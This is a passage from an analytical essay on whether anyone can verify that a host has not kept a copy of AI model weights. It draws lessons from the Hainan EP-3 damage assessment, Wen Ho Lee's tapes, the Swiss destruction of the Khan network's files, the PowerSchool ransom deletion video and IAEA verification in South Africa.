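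The physical evidence supports only the second half of that sentence. Broken platters (the disks inside a drive that hold the data) show that somebody smashed them after the crew had left, but not that anybody read them first. The reviewers presumably inferred the copying because an intelligence service with time and skilled engineers would hardly destroy an American laptop full of secrets without examining it. This is a good inference, but it doesn't depend on the damage. Chinese engineers could have copied the drives without leaving a mark, so the Americans should have assumed copying even if the drives had come back intact.

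Other equipment did carry traces of inspection. The team removed and examined more than 500 pieces and checked about 300 of them for tampering. Chinese engineers had put one piece back upside down and left others without their screws, but on some circuit boards and chips the signs of reverse engineering were visible only under a microscope. Because the engineers' care varied so much between items, the obvious traces were a poor guide to how much else they had examined. The team also looked for listening devices, taking up floorboards and putting cameras into inaccessible spaces. It found none but said that an implant might have been undetectable.

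The reviewers reported negative results with unusual honesty. The crew had damaged the communications supervisor's laptop so badly that the reviewers saw a "very low likelihood" that anyone could recover sensitive material from it. They still listed its contents as a possible compromise, meaning that an unauthorized party might have obtained them, and wrote that recovery "cannot be ruled out." Throughout the assessment, they assumed that China would fully exploit whatever it had obtained.

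Even with this assumption, the Americans did not know what China had obtained. The inventory the crew had left in Okinawa listed document titles but not all the files on the computers. Some files were there by accident, and fragments of deleted ones probably remained. The Americans did not learn that certain classified items had been aboard until they got the aircraft back. This is the completeness problem again, except that the incomplete list was the owner's own. The reviewers recommended keeping an exact copy on the ground of every drive taken aboard. An AI company should have less trouble, since it knows which model it sent and still has the file.

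The reviewers filled some of the gaps by asking the crew, and promised to use the answers only for the damage assessment. The promise was close to what one Los Alamos employee had wanted the year before. But the reviewers did not re-interview the crew until more than 30 days had passed, and by then the accounts had become less accurate.

They also watched for signs that China was using what it had learned. By July 2001 the NSA had seen no change in Chinese communications. This was weak evidence, because three months is a short time to redesign a military's radio procedures, and a government that has learned how others listen to it may hide that knowledge. The reviewers thought it might take several years to judge. In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that American officials had realized the full extent of the loss only in late 2008, after the NSA picked up Chinese intercepts of American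 messages. The Intercept pointed out that he did not explain why anyone connected those intercepts with the aircraft.

### Fifteen hours

The NSA handled its cryptographic keys differently. A key is a string of random numbers that sets up a cipher machine, and the sender and receiver need the same one. American forces normally changed theirs every day. The crew had thrown out an estimated 95% of the keys and codebooks, but 16 items remained, torn up by hand and scattered around the cabin. American experts showed that they could reassemble tape torn in this way, and some of the pieces never came back from China.

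On April 1, the day of the landing, the offices responsible for the keys received instructions to replace all those affected. Within 15 hours they had replaced all but one, which authenticated signals from GPS satellites and had 250,000 users around the world. Nobody had ever replaced that key everywhere at once, and doing so took until April 12.

At the 15-hour mark, the aircraft was on a Chinese airfield, the crew was in detention, and the assessment team would not exist for another 26 days. Nobody had, or was waiting for, evidence that China had copied a key, and many of the old keys were presumably already on the seabed.

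According to the U.S. Navy and NSA, the designers of the cipher machines assume from the day they issue a machine that an enemy will eventually have it, and they make the secrecy of a message depend on the key. The crew had erased the keys stored in the machines left aboard. Earlier incidents had already exposed these types of machine, and parts of one type had turned up on internet auction sites. The reviewers rated the damage from the loss of cryptographic material as low.

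The U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000), in force at the time, covers such losses of communications security (COMSEC) material and applies a national instruction to that service. It defines an incident as anything that *potentially* jeopardizes the security of the material, and another edition counts "known or suspected" tampering. The commander of the unit at fault has 72 hours to appoint someone to investigate. That person then recommends one of three findings: "compromise," "compromise cannot be ruled out," or "no compromise."

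Only the first finding formally turns an incident into what the instruction calls an insecurity. Once officials declare a system compromised, its users must stop encrypting with it, unless a message is operationally essential before the replacement date and they have no other suitable system. The power to order an emergency replacement belongs to the controlling authority, the office in charge of the key, and the instruction lists that power separately from the inquiry. The office can therefore replace a key while the investigator is still deciding what happened to it, or before there is an investigator, as the Hainan keys illustrate.

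The phrase "compromise cannot be ruled out" would have been useful in the two earlier cases. It fits Los Alamos and, strictly speaking, the VA's drive, although the officials who announced the VA result chose words much closer to "no compromise."

The reason for acting so early is mostly cost. Suppose that replacing a key costs $C$, that an enemy's use of the old one would cause a loss of $L$, and that $p$ is the probability that the enemy has it. Replacement is worthwhile whenever

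$$pL > C.$$

If the loss would be a thousand times the cost of replacement, officials should replace the key at any $p$ above 0.1%. An investigation that lowered $p$ from 10% to 1% would not change this decision, so they would gain nothing by waiting for it.

Replacing the keys protected only later messages. China could still read American transmissions from March 31 and April 1 if it had recorded them and could piece the torn keys together. The NSA asked the offices concerned what they had sent on those two days. It had been a weekend, and the vulnerable messages were minor tactical reports that soon went out of date.

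### What nobody can replace

Model weights are more like the software on the analysis laptop than like the keys. The laptop's signal-analysis tools would work as well for China as for the NSA, and would keep working even after the NSA issued new software. The laptop also held the source code, sample signals and tutorials, which the reviewers thought could help China extend the tools. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can likewise run the model and train it further.

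The reviewers complained that American intelligence had no equivalent of key replacement for such material. Its rule was to protect the material at all times and destroy it if it was in danger, and it had no plan if that failed. Almost the only option left was to make the software out of date. The NSA issued a new version roughly every six months, and the one on the laptop reflected American expertise as of early 1999.

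The developer of a copied model can respond in the same way, by building a better one. This helps if the main worry is that a rival will catch up, because a two-year-old model gives less of an advantage than a new one. It helps much less if the worry is what somebody could do with the model. A model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen can still do so after its developer releases a successor. The risk falls only if defenses improve, or if similar help becomes so easy to get that one more copy hardly matters.

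The reviewers graded damage by how well the United States could recover from it. "Low" meant recovery with normal effort, "medium" meant recovery with concerted effort, and "high" meant grave damage with no recovery. They rated the loss of the two most sensitive computers as medium. Their main reason for not rating the analysis laptop higher was that its tools would not help China break American encryption or find flaws in the protection of its own communications. The owner of a copied model may have no way to recover, and if the harm from the copy is also grave, the loss belongs in the "high" grade.

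A developer can replace some things around a model, such as passwords and the encryption keys for files it has not yet sent. It can also alter the version it still offers to customers. This is worth doing because someone with the weights can search at leisure for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, and some of those inputs would also work on the public version. After Hainan, the NSA contacted employees whose names had been aboard and planned to tell several allied governments what China now knew about them. A developer that had lost a model with strong hacking skills could similarly warn software companies. These measures reduce $L$ in the inequality somewhat, but none of them makes the stolen weights useless in the way that a new key makes a stolen one useless for later messages.

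The presumption of compromise therefore applies to weights too, but without the remedy that made it easy to act on. A government can decide within hours to assume that a host has copied a model, and should do so if the host had the readable file and nobody was watching, but it will then have few good options. The presumption is more useful before delivery, when the owner can still choose to send only a model it could tolerate the host keeping. For aircraft, the reviewers similarly recommended carrying only what the mission needs, leaving out the source code, and encrypting what remains.

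The reviewers could make none of the four claims about the software on the smashed drives. They could say *no sign found* about listening devices, and did so with the right reservation. They came close to *no opportunity* for the two laptops in the sea, but the Americans could not watch the area closely enough to be sure of noticing a search. Replacing the keys let the reviewers claim *no usable copy* for later messages, since China had the cipher machines but not the new keys. A host running someone else's model normally has the readable weights on its machines from the first day, so its position is like China's with the undamaged laptop from the galley.

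## Copies that were said to have been destroyed: the Los Alamos tapes, the Khan network's bomb designs and the PowerSchool ransom

When a hosting agreement ends, the developer will want the host to destroy its copy of the weights and give some reason to believe it has. The host could swear to it, let witnesses watch, or point out that cheating would lose it future business. People have relied on all of these assurances for other dangerous files. The American government accepted the sworn word of a weapons scientist, international inspectors watched Swiss officials destroy the design of a nuclear bomb, and a software company paid a thief to delete schoolchildren's records. In each case, more copies existed than the people who accepted the assurance knew of.

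### Seven tapes, then fourteen

In 1993, 1994 and 1997, Wen Ho Lee, who worked in X Division at Los Alamos, copied programs and data for designing nuclear weapons from the lab's secure computers onto pocket-sized tapes. Pincus (2000), in *For Government, Wen Ho Lee Mystery Deepens*, reported that he copied 1.4 GB in 40 hours, spread over 70 days. An ordinary hard disk could now copy that much in seven seconds.

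In their *Statement for the Record* (2000), Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh told Congress how Lee had copied the files. At first he had no tape drive in X Division, so he labeled classified files as unclassified, moved them to the lab's open network, and recorded them on a colleague's drive in another division. The lab's computers logged the transfers under his personal number, which let investigators reconstruct each step. They also found an index of the tapes in a notebook at his home. Ten tapes had held restricted nuclear data. Agents recovered three of them from his office, which left seven unrecovered.

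In January 1999, three days after an FBI interview, Lee began deleting the files he had left on the open network. He asked the computer help desk for advice because they were "not going away." The help desk explained that the system kept a backup of anything a user deleted, and told him how to delete the backups. In three weeks he removed more than 360 files. The lab's experts then recovered the whole directory from an archive. Lee had missed those copies even though he had good reason to be thorough and had used the system for years.

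Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee with 59 counts in December 1999. He said he had destroyed the seven Los Alamos tapes. By September 2000 the two sides had agreed that he would plead guilty to one count, tell the government exactly what had happened to the tapes, and go free. About an hour before the hearing on September 11, his lawyers disclosed that he had also made copies of the tapes, perhaps seven. The chief federal prosecutor in New Mexico, Norman Bay, wrote in an affidavit that he was "dumbfounded, then outraged," according to the Berkeley Daily Planet's *Unsealed documents shed light on Wen Ho Lee plea deal talks*. Prosecutors asked the judge to scrap the deal. Lee's lawyers replied that the agreement had never mentioned copies.

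Two days later the parties signed a new agreement, which broadened the definition of "tapes" to include "any copies, printouts, versions, variants or variations in any medium whatsoever" (U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2000). A deletion clause for model weights could reasonably use similar wording.

The number of missing tapes kept rising.

| Date | Missing tapes | Basis |
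|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 7 | Ten tapes known from logs and notebooks, less three found in Lee's office |
| September 2000 | Up to 14 | Disclosure by Lee's lawyers |
| November 2000 | 17 | Lee's account under questioning, according to an anonymous source |
| December 2000 | Several times seven | FBI estimate |

The figure of 17 comes from an Associated Press story in Northern Nevada Business Weekly. It would match seven missing tapes plus one copy of each of the original ten. Pincus reported the FBI's higher estimate and that Lee said he could not remember how many tapes he had made. Lee may have been evading the question, though someone who made tapes on and off over four years without expecting to account for them might also lose count.

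By the time of the plea, the government had interviewed more than 1,000 witnesses and examined more than a million computer files without learning of the copies. Reno and Freeh said that without the plea talks, "we in all likelihood would never have known." The logs were excellent evidence that files had left the secure network, but they apparently did not help investigators determine what Lee did with the tapes afterwards.

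### What the oath was worth

The new agreement put Lee under considerable pressure to tell the truth. He had to declare in writing, under penalty of perjury, how he had disposed of the tapes and any copies. He then had to answer questions under oath for ten days, six hours a day, and remain available for a year. He also had to identify any storage space he used outside his home and let the government search it. If a judge found it more likely than not that he had knowingly lied about the tapes, the agreement would become void, and thirty-nine of the original counts had carried a possible life sentence.

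The government had questioned Lee's truthfulness throughout the case, and Judge James Parker asked skeptically whether it now considered Lee harmless "simply because he has given a statement under oath." The prosecutor, George Stamboulidis, replied that the government was not relying on the oath alone. He said Lee would not dare lie, because lying under the agreement would leave him far worse off than he had been under the original indictment.

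This is a respectable theory of why testimony counts as evidence, and the formula for inspections applies to it if the detection probability $d$ is the share of people with a hidden copy who would admit it rather than lie under oath. If half would admit it, a sworn denial lowers the chance of a hidden copy from 10% to 5.3%, but if only one in twenty would, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

That share depends on the penalty for lying and on the chance that anyone will prove the lie. Stamboulidis talked mainly about the penalty, which was severe. But to void the agreement, the government would have needed evidence that Lee's account was false, such as a surviving tape or a witness who had seen one. With such evidence, it would hardly have needed his testimony. A liar who had hidden one tape and told nobody would have had little to fear from even the harshest penalty.

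The two sides also provided for a polygraph, which was a weak check. Lee had taken one in December 1998. Attkisson reported in *Wen Ho Lee's Problematic Polygraph* that the Department of Energy's contractor passed him, but the FBI's reviewers later called a crucial answer inconclusive at best. The plea agreement acknowledged that any future test "may be subject to conflicting interpretations." It also barred both sides from showing the results to a court, even in a proceeding to void the agreement, so the government could not use a failed test against Lee there.

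Lee's side revealed the copies when he was about to be held to a sworn account of the tapes. A huge forensic investigation had not revealed them, and the threat of punishment presumably helped prompt the disclosure. Such an admission suggests that the witness has decided to be candid, but also that he had kept quiet for months about something important. Prosecutors argued at the time that Lee might be holding back more.

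### Searching a landfill

Lee told his questioners that he had thrown the tapes into a Dumpster at X Division in January 1999, shortly after losing his security clearance. In late November 2000 the FBI began digging up the county landfill. Agents used dumping records to find the sections that had received trash around January 1999, moved the trash with bulldozers, and searched tons of it with hand rakes. They found more than ten computer tapes, but none was Lee's. Officials told Pincus that this raised new doubts about Lee's story, but that they had no physical evidence to disprove it.

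An unsuccessful search of a 50-acre dump is weak evidence that Lee lied, because the searchers could easily have missed his tapes or dug in the wrong place even if he was telling the truth. Finding the tapes would have supported his account of them, but it could not have shown that nobody copied them during the years before he threw them out.

Throwing a tape away does not destroy it. In *Tapes Expected to Be OK* (McKee, 2000), the president of a data-recovery company said that a strong magnet or a hot fire would ruin such tapes, but that conditions in a landfill would do them little harm. Lee said he had destroyed the tapes, but even if his account of throwing them away was true, they were probably still readable when the agents started digging.

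Reno and Freeh conceded that the FBI had no direct evidence that Lee passed secrets to a foreign government. After so large an investigation, that is a fairly substantial *no sign found*, but it does not establish *no opportunity*, because Lee had kept the tapes for years without supervision. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) concluded that the entire truth would likely never be known. By Lee's account, the tapes were still in his office on December 23, 1998, the day of the disputed polygraph, and a search then could have recovered them.

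### Detention over an unprovable negative

Lee spent 278 days in solitary confinement before his release. At the bail hearings in December 1999, a senior Los Alamos official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance." The FBI warned that Lee might tell a foreign agent where the tapes were with a phrase as harmless-sounding as "Uncle Wen says hello." Parker denied bail. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2000) reported that he cited the unknown fate of the seven tapes, and that the FBI would not agree to release Lee until it had physical evidence.

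Jailing Lee could protect the secrets only if a tape still existed, he alone could lead someone to it, and he intended to do so. If he had destroyed the tapes, there was nothing to protect, and if he had already given them away, it was too late. The government could not show which of these was true. Lee could not rule out the first possibility, though his liberty depended on it, and it is hard to see what physical evidence he could have produced to show that no tape existed.

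Officials who presume that a cipher key is compromised can replace it without finding anyone guilty. In Lee's case the government had nothing to replace, so it acted against the suspect instead. Uncertainty about whether a secret has been copied justifies replacing a key, but it is a poor reason to keep a person in solitary confinement.

The government also did not always behave as if it believed in the danger. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Lee had remained free from March to December 1999, after investigators knew about the downloads, and that the FBI never sought to monitor his communications electronically. He left custody after a hearing in September 2000, with no monitoring. At the hearing, Parker said he was "truly sorry" for having ordered the detention. He told Lee that the conditions had "terribly wronged" him and that the executive branch had led the court astray.

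Reno and Freeh stood by all 59 counts against Lee. Specter (2001), in *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, told the Senate that there was substantial evidence that Lee was a spy, but that nobody would ever know beyond a reasonable doubt. His subcommittee's report defended the plea agreement and the government's view of how sensitive the files were, but criticized Lee's harsh confinement. The government and several news organizations later paid Lee a settlement, according to Attkisson.

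A foreign host accused of keeping a model would be in a similar position, so honest hosts have their own reasons to want strict custody from the start.

### Bomb designs in Switzerland

Abdul Qadeer Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's atomic bomb, ran a smuggling network that supplied nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco, belonged to it. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 MB of the Tinners' computer files, according to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008). The files were encrypted and hard to decipher, but by 2006 the investigators had found designs for a nuclear warhead that was smaller and more advanced than the one Khan had sold to Libya, and compact enough to fit on Iran's and North Korea's missiles.

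On November 14, 2007, the Swiss cabinet decided to destroy the files. Officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, oversaw the destruction. The Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced it the following May and said it was meant to keep the documents from terrorists. Swissinfo's *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed* reported that he also said Switzerland was not allowed to keep them.

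Some people doubted this explanation. A diplomat quoted in Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* said that a country that could guard so many secret bank accounts could guard a few CDs. The Tinners had apparently worked for the CIA, and the diplomat suspected the government of wanting to erase the evidence.

The IAEA's officials were much better witnesses than Lee. They saw the destruction happen, and they had no copies to conceal and no prison sentence to avoid. But they could confirm only the destruction of the files that Swiss officials brought them. Whether the same designs existed elsewhere depended on what had happened to the files before 2004, when the Tinners had them and nobody was watching.

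There were several reasons to think that other copies of the designs existed. Albright, a former weapons inspector, thought the seized computers were unlikely to be the only place the family had stored them. A senior IAEA official told him that others were bound to have received the designs, and wondered how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. Crail relayed a report that the same design had turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. In January 2009, an Associated Press story in Dawn summarized the IAEA's position that members of the network had held highly sensitive information in electronic form, which made it easy to spread, and that some of it might still be in circulation.

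The CIA may have had a copy too. According to Swissinfo, a Swiss parliamentary committee found that six CIA agents had approached Marco Tinner in June 2003 with what they said was a search warrant, and could have had access to sensitive data. Albright expected that the Swiss had also given the United States at least part of the files before they were destroyed. Christoph Blocher, then the justice minister, said he had refused an American request for them.

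### The copies in the prosecutors' archive

The Swiss government did not have a full count of its own copies. In December 2008, thirteen months after the documents were shredded, the justice ministry learned that the Federal Prosecutor's Office still had copies of some of them, according to Swissinfo's *Files emerge in nuclear spy case*. The copies were in the prosecutors' archive in May 2008, when Couchepin told the public that the documents had been destroyed to keep them out of dangerous hands.

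This could have happened without anyone meaning to deceive. Prosecutors copy evidence to work with it, and the people who ordered the destruction evidently did not know about every copy. The IAEA's officials had no way to notice the omission. If they had asked for a sworn statement that the files in front of them were the only copies, an honest Swiss official might well have signed it.

The Swiss cabinet wanted roughly 100 of the rediscovered pages destroyed as well because they were so sensitive, but investigators wanted them as evidence. In July 2009 investigators and the Bern police raided the federal offices that held the pages, according to Swissinfo. The cabinet eventually let prosecutors have the documents with filler text replacing the most dangerous passages, and postponed destroying them until the criminal case was over.

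That took until 2012, when a court accepted a plea bargain. Friedrich Tinner received a two-year suspended sentence, and Urs and Marco received 50 and 41 months, which they had already served in detention. In March 2013 officials destroyed the copies under IAEA supervision, apart from a few documents on uranium enrichment that the agency had asked to keep. The destroyed copies included 58 pages on the manufacture of nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. Switzerland had taken more than five years and two rounds of destruction to dispose of the copies it held.

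The destruction of 2007 also eliminated drives that might have helped investigators trace other copies. The Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011) reports that some files were permanently lost, and that none of the seized storage devices, or the forensic images of other devices, still existed. A drive that has held a stolen design may also hold old emails, dates and traces of other drives once attached to it, which are the best clues to where else the design went. Investigators had presumably studied the drives for years by then, but nobody can re-examine them if a new question comes up.

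Destroying the evidence also weakened the Swiss government's leverage over the people who knew where the designs had gone. The Tinner brothers had refused to tell the Swiss, and Albright warned that their lawyers could now argue that the missing files would have proved them innocent. The Swiss had watched the destruction but had no witness under pressure to talk, whereas the US government had such a witness in Lee's case but had not seen the tapes destroyed.

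The IAEA's presence established that particular drives and papers no longer existed. But there were reports of the same design on computers in other countries, which suggested that other copies existed.

### A video of the deletion

PowerSchool runs the most widely used student information system in American schools. In December 2024 a hacker got in through its customer support portal and copied records that included Social Security numbers, medical information and disciplinary notes. Estimates of the breach's scale vary. Information Security Buzz gave a figure of more than 60 million students and 9.5 million educators, but Whiteboard Advisors gave 60 million as the total number of users the company serves. *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools* (Langreo and Prothero, 2025) gives only "millions."

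PowerSchool paid an undisclosed sum in ransom and received a video of the data being deleted. It then told customers that it had observed the deletion and expected no further spread of the data (Dissent, 2025, *PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*). In May 2025 somebody began sending extortion demands to individual school districts. PowerSchool acknowledged that the sender was using data from the December incident, in a statement quoted in Decoding Cyber's *PowerSchool Paid the Ransom, But It Wasn't Enough*.

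Such a video is the simplest form of copy-then-comply, since the thief need only copy the folder before starting to record. A live video call would have had the same weakness, and so would an expert in the room, unless the expert had been there since the theft. Whiteboard Advisors adds that the video showed the deletion of only some of the data. If so, it did not even appear to show that all the data had been deleted.

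A gang that extorts many companies has a commercial reason not to publish the data of victims who have paid, because the next victim would then refuse to pay. This is a serious argument for trusting the criminals, and it doesn't depend on the video. But it only shows that the gang has a reason not to be *seen* breaking its promise. Secretly keeping a copy costs almost nothing and does the gang's reputation no harm. The copy may also become useful later, when the gang breaks up or a member leaves and no longer cares about its reputation.

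In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and police forces from other countries took over the servers of LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups. Ransomware gangs lock their victims' files and often threaten to publish stolen copies. The agency reported that LockBit's servers still held some data belonging to victims who had paid. This finding was already public when PowerSchool made its decision ten months later.

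PowerSchool defended the payment as the best option for preventing publication, and it may have delayed further demands, which came to light about four months later. Even so, it would have been more accurate to tell customers that the company had paid for deletion than that it had observed it. Districts that believed the data was gone had less reason to warn families or watch for misuse. The Center for Internet Security's *Critical Support for Navigating the PowerSchool Breach* points out that identity theft against a child can go unnoticed for years.

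Matthew Lane, a college student in Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to the hack in 2025 and was sentenced to four years in prison that October. His punishment could not remove copies that other people might have had. The video did not justify PowerSchool in making any of the four claims, and by May 2025 even the weakest was plainly false.

### Copies that nobody had counted

Lee's lawyers disclosed his extra copies, the Swiss ones turned up in an archive, an extortionist revealed PowerSchool's by using the data, and the police found LockBit's by seizing the servers. Nobody discovered these copies by examining the evidence of destruction more closely. A better video or a stricter witness would have made no difference in any of these cases, because the evidence covered only the copies that somebody had chosen to present.

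An extortionist who holds stolen personal data has to show the victim some of it to get paid, which reveals that a copy survives. A government with a warhead design doesn't need to show it to anyone. Albright asked how the authorities would ever learn whether Iran, North Korea or a terrorist group had bought the Tinners' files. Stolen model weights can be sold or used in secret. A criminal who sells access to a stolen model risks exposure with each new customer, while a state can run the model on its own computers without showing it to anybody. Years without any sign of a copy would therefore be some evidence that no criminal is selling access to the model, but very little evidence that no state is using it.

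If a host that has run a frontier model certified that it had deleted the weights, an executive would sign the certificate, and the developer's staff would probably attend a ceremony where technicians wiped the disks. The signature has the weakness that Stamboulidis passed over, and a foreign government could add another by ordering the executive to lie and then protecting him from prosecution. Few such hosts that kept a copy would admit it, so $d$ in the formula would be close to zero.

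Witnessed destruction is still worthwhile, mostly when the host is honest. Even a host that intends to comply can overlook a cached or backup copy, as the Swiss did. Wiping a disk also prevents a burglar or disloyal employee from later taking the weights from it. To find overlooked copies, the developer should ask for a list of every place the weights have ever been, using the Los Alamos definition of a copy, and compare it with the host's transfer records. It should collect those records, and images of the system disks if the host allows it, before any wiping starts, because wiping may destroy the best evidence of where else the weights went.

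## What nuclear inspectors can say about undeclared material: South Africa and Iran

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised by treaty not to build any. The IAEA, whose officials watched the Swiss destroy the Khan network's files, spends most of its effort checking that these countries' uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. It calls this work safeguards. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks, according to Nuclear Engineering International. No other inspection regime is as developed, so the IAEA's record is a fair guide to how well anyone can show that a country has nothing hidden.

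### Correct and complete

Until the early 1990s, inspectors mainly checked that declared material was where a state said it was. At each site, they measured the material and compared the results with the accounting records. Richard Hooper, who managed the later reform of the system, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors tacitly assumed each country's first declaration was complete. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program.

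The agency's staff began to distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. A correct declaration lists only things that exist, while a complete one lists everything. The staff settled on the two words in the office of Hans Blix, then the director general, after debating whether correctness already implied completeness and deciding that it didn't.

The agency needed to see more than the declared material to check whether a country's declaration was complete. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. A country that accepts it reports on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including its nuclear research and manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples elsewhere. They compare their findings with satellite images,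 trade journals, scientific papers and tips from other governments. For example, they ask a country to explain why it imports more uranium than its declared plants could use.

Even so, Hooper wrote that completeness cannot be "effectively addressed without a high level of co-operation with the State." North Korea cooperated well at first, but its cooperation quickly declined once inspectors' measurements disagreed with its declaration. In 2003 the agency still could not say whether the declaration was complete.

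### Balancing the books on uranium

The most powerful test of completeness relies on the fact that uranium doesn't appear or vanish. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that bombs need, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant sorts the atoms into a product with more uranium-235 and a leftover, called tails, with less. Over the life of the plant,

$$\text{U-235 fed in} = \text{U-235 in products} + \text{U-235 in tails} + \text{U-235 in waste and losses}.$$

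The table shows a material balance for an imaginary plant whose owner has secretly removed 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. All the figures are invented.

| | Uranium (kg) | U-235 content | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 100,000 | 0.70% | 700.0 |
| Highly enriched product | 200 | 90% | 180.0 |
| Low-enriched product | 2,000 | 3% | 60.0 |
| Tails | 97,000 | 0.45% | 436.5 |
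| Waste and losses | 780 | 0.70% | 5.5 |
| Total accounted for | 99,980 | | 682.0 |
| Missing | 20 | | 18.0 |

The owner has removed only one part in 5,000 of the uranium, which inspectors would be unlikely to notice by weight. But the missing uranium is so highly enriched that it contains 2.6% of the uranium-235. The IAEA's threshold for a bomb is about 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and the missing 18 kg of uranium-235 is most of that amount.

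An innocent explanation fits almost as well. If the tails contained 0.469% uranium-235 instead of 0.450%, the missing 18 kg would be in the tails. Inspectors therefore need very accurate measurements of a huge quantity of nearly worthless material, some of which the plant may have produced decades earlier.

A material balance also depends on knowing how much uranium went into the plant. If the owner had fed in undeclared uranium, the books could still balance. Inspectors guard against this by checking mines and imports, and by calculating from operating records how much the plant could have produced.

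### Fifteen years of records

South Africa completed its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and had six by the end of 1989, with parts for a seventh. The president ordered them dismantled in February 1990. By September 6, 1991, technicians had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state nuclear company. South Africa's safeguards agreement entered into force ten days later. The country listed the uranium in its October declaration but didn't disclose that it had come from bombs.

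Many people already suspected that South Africa had a weapons program, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's declaration was complete. In September 1992 the team reported that it had "found no evidence" that the lists of sites and material were incomplete, a finding repeated in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs.

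The team was right about the uranium, because the inventory included the metal from the bombs, but its finding did not rule out that South Africa had built weapons. Demetrius Perricos headed the team that later examined the weapons program. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, he recalled that the inspectors would have had to raise the subject of weapons themselves, because nobody would make that much highly enriched uranium just to fuel one research reactor. He may be right, although Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, points out in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the 1992 report did not mention any signs of a weapons program.

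The team had also reported that its uranium-235 balances for South Africa's two enrichment plants did not add up. The pilot plant mattered most, because it had made the uranium for the bombs. To find out whether any was missing, inspectors used hand calculators to reconstruct 15 years of the plant's operation.

They could do this only because the plant's staff had broken their own rules by keeping the records. The inspectors took small samples of the paper, and agencies from several countries, including the FBI, dated the samples and reached the same result. One inspector said he never doubted the records were genuine, because he came to recognize the writers' habits and didn't think anyone could fake them.

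Some uranium had gone into the waste, which filled thousands of drums on a hill. The inspectors wanted to choose drums at random, but this was difficult when they picked the last drum in the last row, and the hill was full of cobras. They also had to allow for chemical losses specific to the gas and building materials used in that plant.

By September 1993 the agency had made 22 inspection trips and examined many thousands of operating records. The discrepancy at the pilot plant had shrunk enough that the agency called it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent with the uranium fed in. The agency also found that the plant could not have made significantly more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. This is a much stronger result than finding no sign of undeclared material, because the inspectors had calculated how much uranium there should be and then found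 about that much.

### Trucks of paper in the desert

The agency had much less success with the documents. On March 17, 1993, de Klerk ordered the destruction of the papers describing the weapons program. Officials finished on March 23, the day before his announcement, so the inspectors who arrived to verify the program's end had to work from what was left.

Enough records survived to trace the highly enriched uranium from the bombs back to the Atomic Energy Corporation. But the staff had not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because they considered it ordinary metal. The IAEA could say only that it had "no indication" that substantial amounts were missing. Kelley (2023), writing as a participant in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says the agency was well able to account for the uranium, but not to verify the development and destruction of the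 weapons. His first lesson is not to destroy evidence before anyone can analyze it thoroughly, a mistake the Swiss repeated 14 years later.

The South Africans had kept some weapon parts and the logbooks recording how they had built each bomb. Perricos and a colleague who could follow Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault comparing the parts with the logbooks. Someone could have used the logbooks to start again, so once the comparison was finished, the inspectors loaded the program's remaining papers onto large trucks, drove them into the desert and burned them.

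When asked about copies, Perricos said, "we don't know." The South Africans had assured him that, for their own security, they had never allowed any. The IAEA itself had made a copy, in the form of detailed notes taken by Perricos and his colleague. Blix had ordered an assistant to lock the notes in a safe. Perricos believed that they had passed from one director general to the next, but had no idea what had become of them.

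The South African case comes close to a controlled comparison between verifying matter and verifying information. The country cooperated as fully on the documents as on the uranium, letting inspectors go "anytime, anyplace." Inspectors could check its account of the uranium against physical evidence covering 15 years, but they had to take its word about copies of the documents.

The agency sensibly counted a weapon part as destroyed if, among other things, nobody could restore it faster or more cheaply than design or build a new one. A wiped disk would meet that standard if it had held the only copy of a model's weights. But if another copy is in a drawer, the holder can restore the model in minutes, while training a new one might take months and a lot of money.

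### From no indication to a conclusion

South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol in 2002, and the IAEA first gave the country its most favorable assessment, called the broader conclusion, in its report for 2010. Heinonen quotes the agency as finding "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" and concluding on this basis that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities." South Africa's governor at the agency told its board in *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty* that reaching this conclusion had taken nearly 18 years.

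The wording goes from *no sign found* to a claim about all the nuclear material in the country, which is a big logical step. The agency justifies this step by having looked in many different ways, with enough access that it would probably have noticed a secret program. In terms of Bayes' rule, it believes its detection probability $d$ is high. A secret weapons program needs uranium, buildings, machines and skilled people, so this belief is usually reasonable, but not certain.

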